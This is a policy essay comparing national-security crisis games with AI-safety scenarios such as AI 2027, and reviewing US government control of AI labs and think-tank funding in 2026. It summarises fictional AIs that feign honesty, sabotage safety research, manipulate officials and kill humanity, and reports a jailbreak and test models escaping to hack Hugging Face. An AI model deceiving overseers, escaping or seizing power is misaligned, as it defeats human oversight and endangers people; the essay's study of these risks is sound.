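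The argument for precautions is strong when they don't change what China does. Suppose officials put the chance of a Chinese crash programme at 20 percent, and that it would do 100 units of harm to an unprepared United States, for an expected loss of 20. A precaution that costs the equivalent of 5 units and halves the harm reduces the total to 15 (0.2 × 50 + 5). But if the precaution frightens Beijing and doubles the chance of a crash programme, the total rises to 25 (0.4 × 50 + 5), which is worse than doing nothing.

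Stronger cyberdefences, better intelligence and early warning of new diseases are probably harmless precautions. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is meant to be harmless too, by making the American AI industry more resilient. An American crash programme, or a public debate about bombing Chinese data centres, is much more likely to create the rival it is meant to guard against. Planners who say they must assume the worst should therefore show how Beijing would see each precaution, which requires a better model of Beijing's decisions than a script.

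*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), by Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, identifies a risk that the calculation omits. Kahl argues that the two countries are pursuing leadership in AI in different ways. If so, spending to win a race to AGI may leave the United States weaker in the areas where China is competing, such as robotics or selling cheap systems to other countries.

### Putting someone in Beijing's chair

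The simplest remedy is to have people play China. Some experimental evidence suggests that this works better than imagining China's decisions from the American side. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong gave people descriptions of nine real conflicts and asked them to predict what the parties had decided. Guessing at random would have been right 28 percent of the time. University students who tried to imagine themselves in the parties' roles were right 33 percent of the time, and naval postgraduates, who had more relevant experience, were right 31 percent of the time. When people each took one role and acted out the conflict in groups, they were right 60 percent of the time.

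The likely reason is that players have to respond to moves they didn't choose, which is hard to simulate alone. This favours a live Chinese team over the "if I were Xi" method. But the conflicts in the experiment didn't involve AGI, and the result doesn't show that China specialists would play Beijing better than anyone else. Specialists should at least know how the Politburo receives advice and which ministries disagree, though they may also have fixed opinions about what China always does.

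RAND runs its games often, so it could fairly easily test whether scripting China's decisions changes the American recommendations. It could randomly assign some groups to the scripted version of Two Moonshots and others to a version in which specialists decide how Beijing responds to the players' advice. If the recommendations came out much the same, the script would be good enough for producing them. A third version could have China pursue AI adoption and ignore AGI. Sullivan and Feldman already leave open whether China races or imitates, in an article that Kritik Bakış reprinted.

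Using Chinese-language sources takes even less effort, and much can depend on a single phrase, as with the two meanings of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A script that quoted the original terms alongside competing translations would let players argue about them, as real intelligence analysts would. Think tanks can also bring in Chinese scholars. RAND's *Stabilizing US-China Rivalry* had five outside authors, including Jie Dalei, Feng Zhang and Lu Chuanying. The Hoover Institution (2025) took a smaller step that October, when it put specialists on China and on crisis simulation on one panel about AI crises between the two countries.

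Scholars in China can't always speak freely, and they may not know what their leaders intend. Joint exercises have the same weakness, and each side would also hold back its real plans. No published result shows that joint exercises improve decisions about AGI. Still, they could be useful without either side revealing its war plans. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, AI agents that nobody controls are spreading through both countries' networks. American and Chinese officials could rehearse that turn together to find out who would answer the phone, in which language, and what each side would need to hear before it believed the other.

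## How the scenarios picture government control of AI companies

If American and Chinese officials agreed to shut down a rogue AI, private companies would have to carry out most of the shutdown, because they own the models, the data centres and much of the network. The scenarios give governments five main ways to get companies to act, ranging from asking for information to running the AI project themselves. The published accounts rarely name a statute, so some of the legal powers below are the closest existing matches to what the scenarios describe.

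| Arrangement | Who commands | Legal power | What the company receives | What sets it off in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing | The company | Its consent, or a clause in a government contract | Warnings about threats | Criminals misuse a model the government backed (FlowGPT) |
| Contracts and security help | The company, with the government as a large customer | Spending that Congress approves | Money, energy, data, protection from spies | A Chinese crash programme, then an American claim of AGI (Two Moonshots) |
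| Conditions on release | The company builds the model and officials decide who may use it | None named; perhaps export controls | Permission to sell | An AI-designed virus (Viral Uplift) |
| Emergency direction | The president, through the departments | None named; perhaps the Defense Production Act | Little, perhaps compensation | A cyberattack through robots and power supplies (Robot Insurgency) |
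| State-run project | The government | None named; probably a new law | Contracts or a buyout | Fear that a rival will get AGI first |

Information-sharing places little burden on companies, but officials learn only what the companies tell them. Smith and colleagues report that players in Robot Insurgency thought the government might need AI laboratories as partners just to analyse a rogue model, since most AI talent works in the private sector. A laboratory whose own agent had escaped could be the government's main suspect as well as its best source of expertise.

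Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to share safety test results with the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office, according to Loesel (2026) in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*.

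Companies may welcome government contracts and help with security, as the company in *Two Moonshots* does. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible, without government help, to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility. A company that came to depend on this protection would find it harder to refuse later government requests.

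Stronger forms of government control have a weaker legal basis. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies the Defense Production Act and the export regulations as promising tools, but concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. RAND's *The New '90s* has the government control AGI development directly, and *AI 2027* raises the possibility of nationalisation. To run such a project, a real government would first need even more legal authority than licensing requires, as well as the money.

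### The call for a Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal for the heaviest form of government control is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the U.S. relationship with China, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

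One proposal has two main tools. The executive branch would be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defence would also give parts of the AI industry a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that lets the government get industrial goods ahead of other buyers. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so a company outside the programme might wait longer for chips even though the government had never told it to do anything.

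These tools are lighter than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. The original Manhattan Project also used contractors. DuPont built and ran the Hanford plutonium plant, but the Army owned it and decided what it made. An AGI contract could leave the company just as little control, or it could be an ordinary purchase. The recommendation doesn't settle who would own the finished AGI or whether a company could sell it.

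The commission's definition of AGI is also very demanding, since it requires a system to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The United States could have machines that most people called AGI and still be years from the programme's goal. The commission held six hearings that year, none specifically on AGI.

In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* urged the president to organise "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Two months later, the think tank's founder, Eric Schmidt, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposes a Manhattan-style project partly because rivals might sabotage it.

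Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to racing at all, calling it a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). That objection also applies to private companies racing each other, so it doesn't show that a government would do worse. A government might find it easier to stop, because it wouldn't have investors to satisfy. But officials would also find it hard to explain pausing a programme that Congress had funded to beat China.

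In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), RAND's Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, recommend a large national programme like Apollo, which was public and civilian. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 percent of US output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. Their AGI programme would fund education, help for small businesses, energy, safety research and alternatives to current AI methods.

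They make three main objections to the Manhattan model:

- Secret, military development would destroy public trust. They compare it to nuclear power, which lost support through its association with weapons despite causing only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years.
- It would start a construction race that China might win. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and was expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States.
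- AGI is a general-purpose technology, so a country gains most by spreading it widely.

The third objection is the strongest, for the same reasons that generally favour adoption over invention. The second also applies to their own Apollo programme, which would need huge amounts of electricity too. Egan and colleagues' account suggests that accidents set nuclear power back more than its link with weapons did. If so, preventing accidents matters more to public trust than whether a general or a civilian is in charge.

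Supporters of a Manhattan Project can reply that an open programme would give its discoveries to China. Chessen and Martell partly accept this, since they want to protect expensive models from theft. They also warn that a secretive, centralised project would concentrate power, which seems right. Their alternative would be less secretive, but federal officials would still decide who received $100 billion a year.

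A takeover would also face practical obstacles. Investors value the leading companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so a buyout could cost several times Apollo's annual budget. Some researchers are foreigners who might not get security clearances. Others could resign, and jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, treats the staff's unwritten knowledge as a limit on what coercion can achieve.

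### What Washington did in 2026

The year's first big confrontation was over a contract. The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", which HSF Kramer (2026) says included fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court.

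In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could help design a biological virus would apparently fall outside the scheme. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

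Ten days later, on a Friday at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of all its users, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the law firm Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives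 also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

The government's legal authority was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found that authority plausible. Under the export rules, revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this rule is a strained fit for a model that stays on the company's computers, because users receive only its answers and Commerce has said that potential access to answers that don't exist yet isn't a release. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025. Anthropic complied, so the government's legal theory apparently wasn't tested in court.

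On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison 2026). By then, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed to giving the government access to future frontier models before release, sharing information about jailbreaks rapidly, and providing computing power for joint research. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

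On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had requested the limit and knew who the partners were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the federal government. In July the administration approved a broad launch.

### Voluntary in name

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Adam Conner reached much the same conclusion from the political left in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argued that no single step created a licence, but that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

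Suppose, using made-up numbers, that joining the scheme would cost a company $50 million in delays and a forced withdrawal would cost it $500 million. The company would save money on average by joining if refusal raised the chance of a forced withdrawal by more than 10 percentage points. After 12 June, its lawyers could easily believe that refusal would raise the chance by that much.

An ordinary licensing system would at least tell companies what they had to do and let them appeal. The White House says it finished its framework on 1 August, but hasn't published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the group Protect Democracy filed a month later to obtain the rules, the list of participating companies and the legal basis. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, noted that outsiders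 still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. The question about sharing affects an existing safety check, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes how companies now have to plan their releases, but the arrangement is less settled than the term suggests. OpenAI delayed its release because it was asked to, and the order of 2 June still disclaims any power to require a delay.

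### What the scenarios got right and what they missed

A common theme of RAND's Two Moonshots was that players wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies. They were right to want one. Girven reported this theme eight months before Washington tried to improvise such a framework. The day after the June directive, Hendrix (2026) complained about the lack of one in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. RAND's games had been built to find that gap.

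The FlowGPT exercises anticipated the market's response to Anthropic's shutdown by including a freely downloadable competitor. Lawfare reports that the day after the shutdown, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised its borderless access. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. The competitor in the exercises mainly helps criminals, whereas Z.ai and Sakana were also courting ordinary customers who feared that Washington might cut them off. CEPA adds that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders who had been using the American models.

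The scenarios were less accurate about what would prompt government control. The governments in them mostly respond to an attack, an epidemic or a Chinese programme. In June, the government acted on a report that someone could get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic knew of no harm that had resulted, and AGI was not a factor in the government's decision.

The scenarios also tend to present the arrangements as separate options, with officials choosing how much control they need. In 2026, Washington used a heavy measure and obtained lighter ones, including early access and information-sharing. Robot Insurgency cannot simulate this ordinary bargaining because nobody plays a company. A player representing Anthropic could have refused the Pentagon's terms, asked a judge to intervene, or pointed out that an order about foreigners would also cut off American hospitals.

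No state-run project has appeared, although *The Cairo Review* describes the United States as on a path of "soft nationalization", a broad term. Officials have gained influence over when companies release models and who gets them first, but the companies still own the models and pay for the research. A scenario about a regulator without set rules would resemble 2026 more than The New '90s does, with its close and willing partnership between government and companies.

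The most serious omission is the danger from the government itself. Players in the American games advise a president who is assumed to be acting in good faith. Conner imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. If the framework were unpublished, voters might never find out. The same secrecy could help a company owned by the president's friends.

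Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The proposed safeguards are mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. These would work best with a time limit, letting officials act within hours but requiring them to justify the restriction to a judge within days. The judge would probably need classified evidence and independent technical advice, and a company could still lose several days of business to a false alarm.

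## How they differ from the scenarios of AI-safety groups

AI-safety groups worry centrally that a government might abuse its power over AI, a danger the American crisis games leave out. These groups exist mainly to keep advanced AI under human control, and several also write scenarios, in which the greatest threat usually comes from the AI itself. The contest between the United States and China matters there mostly because it gives people a reason to ignore warning signs.

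### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They finished the grimmer ending first, then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research. In early 2026, its models speed up improvements to its training methods by 50 percent. By March 2027, the company is running 200,000 copies of an AI that programs better than any human, and its training methods improve four times as fast as they would without AI. AI as a whole improves only about twice as fast, because roughly half of past progress came from more computing power, which programmers can't supply. By September, 300,000 copies of a successor called Agent-4 are making a year's progress in methods every week.

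Agent-4's goals go wrong through ordinary training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. OpenBrain also rewards honesty, but in most areas it can't check the answers, so it can't tell honest claims from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 therefore learns to succeed and to look honest. It treats the company's rules as an annoyance and secretly works on making its successor loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some safety research, which suggests that it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work.

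A whistleblower leaks their memo. China's leading laboratory, which has stolen an earlier model, is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials and persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons. China's AI makes the same claim about the United States in Beijing. The two governments eventually agree to replace both systems with a peaceful one, but the rival AIs have secretly designed it to serve themselves. The new system kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030.

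In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Outside researchers join the project, catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies and get it shut down. OpenBrain replaces it with a less capable model that reasons in plain English, so that people can check its thinking. The president transfers most of the other leading American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Humanity survives, but a small group holds enormous power, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't recommend this ending either.

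### A recommendation and four strategies

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario about what governments should do. It describes a deal between the United States and China in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. In the launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) put the date without a deal at 2030. Under the deal, all AI research becomes public, so each government can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each could destroy the other's data centres. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

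The group recommends the deal but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. The consequences it describes are its predictions of what would happen if they did. A reader who doubts that Washington and Beijing would ever sign can still ask whether the plan would work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, dates from 2000 and now concentrates on reducing the risk of catastrophe and extinction from advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its Technical Governance Team, describes four broad courses that the world could take and lists about 400 research questions about them. The team rates each course for the risks of losing control of AI, misuse, war, and getting stuck with a bad regime:

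- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. MIRI rates the first three risks low and the last medium.
- In the US National Project, Washington races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. The risk of misuse is low, and the others are high.
- Light-Touch resembles today's world, with private companies and little regulation. The risks of losing control and of misuse are high, and the others are medium.
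- In Threat of Sabotage, countries slow one another down by threatening to wreck each other's projects, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. War is the highest risk.

These ratings are the team's judgements, and they differ sharply from RAND's. RAND counts The New '90s, its version of a successful national project, as a gain for the United States. MIRI thinks pursuing such a project would probably be unacceptably dangerous, partly because racing leaves little time to find out whether anyone can control the AI. MIRI favours a halt, though it accepts that one would be difficult to implement. RAND's counterpart to the halt is The Corked Bottle, in which both powers cheat on the treaty.

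The off switch is easier to support than the halt, because an official who thinks extinction is far-fetched might still want a way to stop AI development after a terrorist attack or a serious accident.

### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a research game in which teams play governments and companies, and nobody fixes the ending beforehand. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each, compared with two hours for a typical RAND session.

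Two teams usually play states and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others are doing. A "technology tree" shows which discoveries depend on which. The facilitator works out the results of all the choices together, taking into account each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

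The preprint of the same title by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) lists twelve recurring patterns. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Companies usually sided with their own governments. Taiwan often came up but didn't determine the outcome. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, which usually happened only when governments stepped in.

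Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, which counts against the idea that the first to get there wins everything. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, one company dominates the American industry. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a more crowded race, with two strong competitors only a month behind OpenBrain.

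The evidence for these patterns is fairly weak. An elicitation expert asked the game's three senior facilitators what they had seen, so the findings depend on what they remembered and thought worth mentioning. One purpose of the game is to make players more aware of catastrophic risks. Its designers also wrote the technology tree, so simultaneous arrival may partly reflect how they arranged the discoveries.

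### The two approaches compared

| | AI-safety groups | Security think tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show how people could lose control of AI, and how to prevent it | Prepare governments for AI's effects on power, war and public safety |
| Claim to likelihood | A best guess in *AI 2027*; a recommendation with predicted effects in *AI 2040* | Usually none |
| Detail | Often month by month, with figures for chips, copies and research speed | A few pages for each future, or two turns of one crisis |
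| Speed of progress | About 15 months from superhuman programmer to vast superintelligence in *AI 2027* | Usually a fixed level of AI, with little about how it got there |
| Source of danger | AI with goals its makers didn't intend, and power in too few hands | Rival states, criminals and accidents, with rogue AI as one case among several |
| Main actor | AI companies, and later the AI | The president and senior advisers |
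| Role of China | A thief and close follower in *AI 2027*; a partner in *AI 2040* | A rival, and sometimes a necessary partner in an emergency |
| Preferred response | Slow down under an agreement that each side can verify | Stay ahead, deter attacks and prepare to absorb shocks |

The columns describe tendencies, and some works don't fit them. For instance, Frelinger and Mueller want neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace.

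The largest difference is where the story begins. In *AI 2027*, the crucial decision comes while Agent-4 is still inside the company's data centres, and humanity would survive instead of going extinct if two committee members changed their minds. RAND's *Robot Insurgency* begins after rogue agents have escaped and attacked. Its players learn a lot about what the government lacks in an emergency, but the script gives them no chance to question the company that trained the agents. Safety scenarios are better for finding easy remedies because they start with the cause of the danger.

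Stipulating what the AI does, without explaining why, has advantages too. RAND doesn't need a correct theory of how machines acquire goals, because its players would need much the same list of equipment to disconnect whether the agents had escaped through deceit or an engineer's mistake. A stipulated scenario also doesn't depend on a date. When forecasters miss a predicted date, readers may reject the mechanism too, even though training would shape Agent-4's goals the same way in 2035.

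Both bodies of work are weak on China, for different reasons. RAND's designers usually fix Beijing's moves in advance. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leader simply adopts Silicon Valley's view of AGI in mid-2026 and starts nationalising AI research. Public evidence gives this only limited support, since it mostly shows a government interested in AI adoption. But the scenario also has China, three months behind in late 2027, offer unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. Washington refuses because it is winning. A crisis game that puts all its players on the American side could usefully include that offer.

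### Borrowing in both directions

*AI 2027* borrows a good deal from national-security research and practice. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They grade OpenBrain's defences on a scale that RAND devised for protecting AI models, and they link to a CNAS report in estimating how many banned chips China smuggles. In their story, the Pentagon gives its contract with OpenBrain a DX rating, the priority that the US-China commission had recommended for its proposed Manhattan Project for AGI.

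Ideas from AI safety have also spread among security analysts. In 2023, Pavel and colleagues set aside the question of whether AI threatened humanity's existence, saying that governments would need new rules either way. Their 2025 set of scenarios includes The AGI Coup, which appeared three months after *AI 2027* and has much the same plot as that scenario's race ending. Safety researchers had described such takeovers for years, so the resemblance doesn't show where RAND got the idea. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) is a working paper about misaligned AI as a national-security problem.

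In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out and hacked into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), an article in The National Interest, used the incident to argue for stronger federal oversight. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, also posted the article. A few years earlier, a safety group would have been more likely to publish an article like that.

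### What each side gets wrong about the other

Security analysts can fairly object that a detailed story is unlikely to come true. If *AI 2027* depended on ten independent events, each with an 80 percent chance, the whole sequence would have only an 11 percent chance (0.8^10). Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that they depict one of many possible futures. Their better defence is that the ending doesn't need every step, since OpenBrain could still trust a system that was deceiving it even if China failed to steal Agent-2. The detail also lets an engineer identify exactly which step is wrong, which is hard to do with eight short stories.

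Another objection is that safety writers give AI whatever powers the plot requires. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival with AGI. Deterrence works well against a foreign enemy but poorly against Agent-5, an adviser that both governments trust and that gains power by giving good advice until officials can't manage without it. The scenario's weak point is its claim that Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans. A reader who doubts that a machine could become so persuasive has a reason to doubt the rest.

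In a comment on the launch post for *AI 2040*, a reader named Tóth Csaba objected that the plan seems to assume that American leaders will have accepted the safety community's view of AI by 2028. The reader also asked why the government wouldn't simply take over the companies, given how unpopular they are. The AI Futures Project is recommending a policy, so it can reasonably assume that somebody adopts it, but persuading a president is probably the hardest part of the plan.

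Safety groups mostly criticise the security proposals for what they leave unexamined. The AI Futures Project believes that most AI policy proposals fail "scenario scrutiny", a test in which you try to write a detailed, plausible story of the proposal succeeding. Under Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, strong defences would help if China attacked American data centres, but they would do little if the dangerous AI was already running inside those data centres with its owner's approval. In that case the strategy would succeed only if someone at the company noticed in time and had the authority to stop it, so the strategy would need a plan for that person.

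Frelinger and Mueller could answer that resilience, unlike a slowdown, doesn't need China's agreement. This is a good reason to start on resilience now, but it doesn't make resilience sufficient if the safety groups are right about how AI acquires its goals.

MIRI's objection to racing is harder for security planners to answer. If nobody can control superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first. Pavel and colleagues at RAND partly accept this in their safety recommendation, but they also recommend investing in American leadership and don't say which should take priority when the two conflict.

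### What officials think about losing control

The September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology gives a rough idea of how far apart the two audiences still are. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered participants $150 each. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people completed the survey. Eighty-seven percent were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute supported the work.

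Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. The middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so respondents weren't reacting to it.

The respondents don't represent the whole national-security workforce. More than 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and the institute warns that its sample may overrepresent people who think AI is important. But even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have put the chance below 10 percent, about 28 percent of those invited put it at 10 percent or more (97 of 350, if nearly all the respondents answered that question). This shows that the worry is no longer confined to safety groups.

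Another of the survey's headline results is weaker than it sounds. According to the foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But only 56 people gave usable answers on both the risk and the acceptable level, and the majority was 61 percent of them, or about 34 people. That is fewer than a third of the sample.

The two audiences still disagree about who is dangerous and what would happen if humans lost control of AI. Asked for the top three threats that AI poses to American security, 72 percent of respondents named misuse by adversaries, while 39 percent named humans gradually giving up decisions to AI. A majority also put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Someone who held that view and gave the median answer on control (33 percent) would put the chance that losing control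 leads to extinction below about 3 percent (1 ÷ 33), whereas MIRI thinks extinction would probably follow.

Some of this gap may come from the wording. "Outside human control" could describe Agent-5, but it could also describe a trading program that runs for an afternoon before anyone can stop it. One respondent's worries included people not fully understanding what they had handed over to AI. The institute could test this by asking safety researchers the same questions with a few concrete cases attached.

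If think tanks and AI-safety groups do disagree about whether people could recover from a loss of control, that explains much of the difference between their scenarios. RAND rehearses the emergency, which makes sense for people who expect to recover from it. Those who expect the loss to be permanent will want to spend the money on the months before, when a committee can still vote to stop.

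## Who pays for the work and whether it shows

Some of the philanthropists who support AI-safety groups also pay for RAND's crisis games. CNAS, CSIS and the Atlantic Council take money from such donors too, and from weapons makers and governments. Critics suspect that safety donors encourage analysts to exaggerate the danger of catastrophe, and that defence and technology donors encourage them to exaggerate the rivalry with China.

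### What each kind of money buys

A government that commissions a study has the most control, because it chooses the question and can decline to order another. Going by the figures in *How We're Funded*, federal agencies supplied about 71 percent of RAND's $469.7 million revenue in fiscal 2025. The Pentagon and other national-security agencies alone supplied about 39 percent.

For a project grant, the think tank usually proposes the question and the funder chooses among proposals. For example, the Carnegie Corporation gave CNAS $505,000 in 2024 for work on US-Chinese competition in emerging technologies, according to Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which draws on tax filings.

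The recipient of an unrestricted gift chooses what to work on, though the donor can decide not to give again. Institutional funds, such as income from past investments, give outsiders the least control. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that it drew about $10.7 million from such funds in fiscal 2025.

The categories overlap. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million and then $10.5 million, both to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. But the foundation announced what Matheny would spend the money on, including a training programme in technology policy, and counted the larger gift as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. It didn't set the research questions, but it probably wouldn't have made the second gift if Matheny had spent the first on something unrelated to its interests.

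### Who paid for the AGI reports

Pavel and colleagues paid for the eight AGI futures with gifts from unnamed donors and RAND's operating income. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a further $6 million gift that Matheny allocated to the centre where they worked. The gift came after July 2024 and the futures appeared in July 2025, so it may have helped pay for them, but neither document links the two.

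The Robot Insurgency report gives much more detail about its funding. Smith and colleagues name eight sources of gifts or gift recommendations: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, Longview, Founders Pledge, DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact and the Swedish foundation Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, follows Open Philanthropy's advice. Tallinn, who helped build Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was an early investor in Anthropic. RAND also contributed operating income and started the research itself, without a government client.

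By November 2026, the funders were again unnamed. Sytsma and colleagues credit "RAND's own resources" for their report on the economic games, meaning operating income, unrestricted gifts and distributions from RAND's long-term investment fund. Some of that money still comes from outside funders. RAND's list of unrestricted donors includes Longview and a fund advised by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The operating income presumably comes mostly from government work, since federal agencies supplied 92 percent of RAND's US contract and grant revenue.

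Philanthropy has become much more important to RAND as a whole. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners*, an article from around 2020, put RAND's philanthropic contributions at $9.9 million. RAND's audited accounts show $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 and $96.7 million in fiscal 2025. Its funding page gives a lower figure for 2025, $59.2 million, probably because the accounts also count firm promises of future donations. Donors restricted the timing or purpose of about three-quarters of the $96.7 million.

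CNAS says Coefficient Giving supports the project that includes *Superpowers and AGI*. Grantable also lists a $1.9 million grant to CNAS from Good Ventures in 2024 for AI policy and governance. The weapons maker Northrop Grumman and the State Department each gave CNAS $500,000 or more in fiscal 2020, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*. Companies that join CNAS's partnership programme get private briefings and access to its experts.

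CSIS and the Atlantic Council group donations into bands by amount. The table draws on three CSIS lists (*Corporations*, *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* and *Foundation and Nonprofit*) and the Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026).

| Selected donors | CSIS | Atlantic Council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons makers | General Atomics, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX: $250,000 or more each | Saab: $500,000–$999,999; General Atomics, Northrop Grumman: $250,000–$499,999; Lockheed Martin, RTX: $100,000–$249,999 |
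| Technology companies | Amazon: $250,000 or more; Google, Microsoft: $100,000–$249,999; Meta, Nvidia: $50,000–$99,999 | Amazon Web Services: $500,000–$999,999; Google: $250,000–$499,999; Meta, Microsoft: $100,000–$249,999; Nvidia: $50,000–$99,999 |
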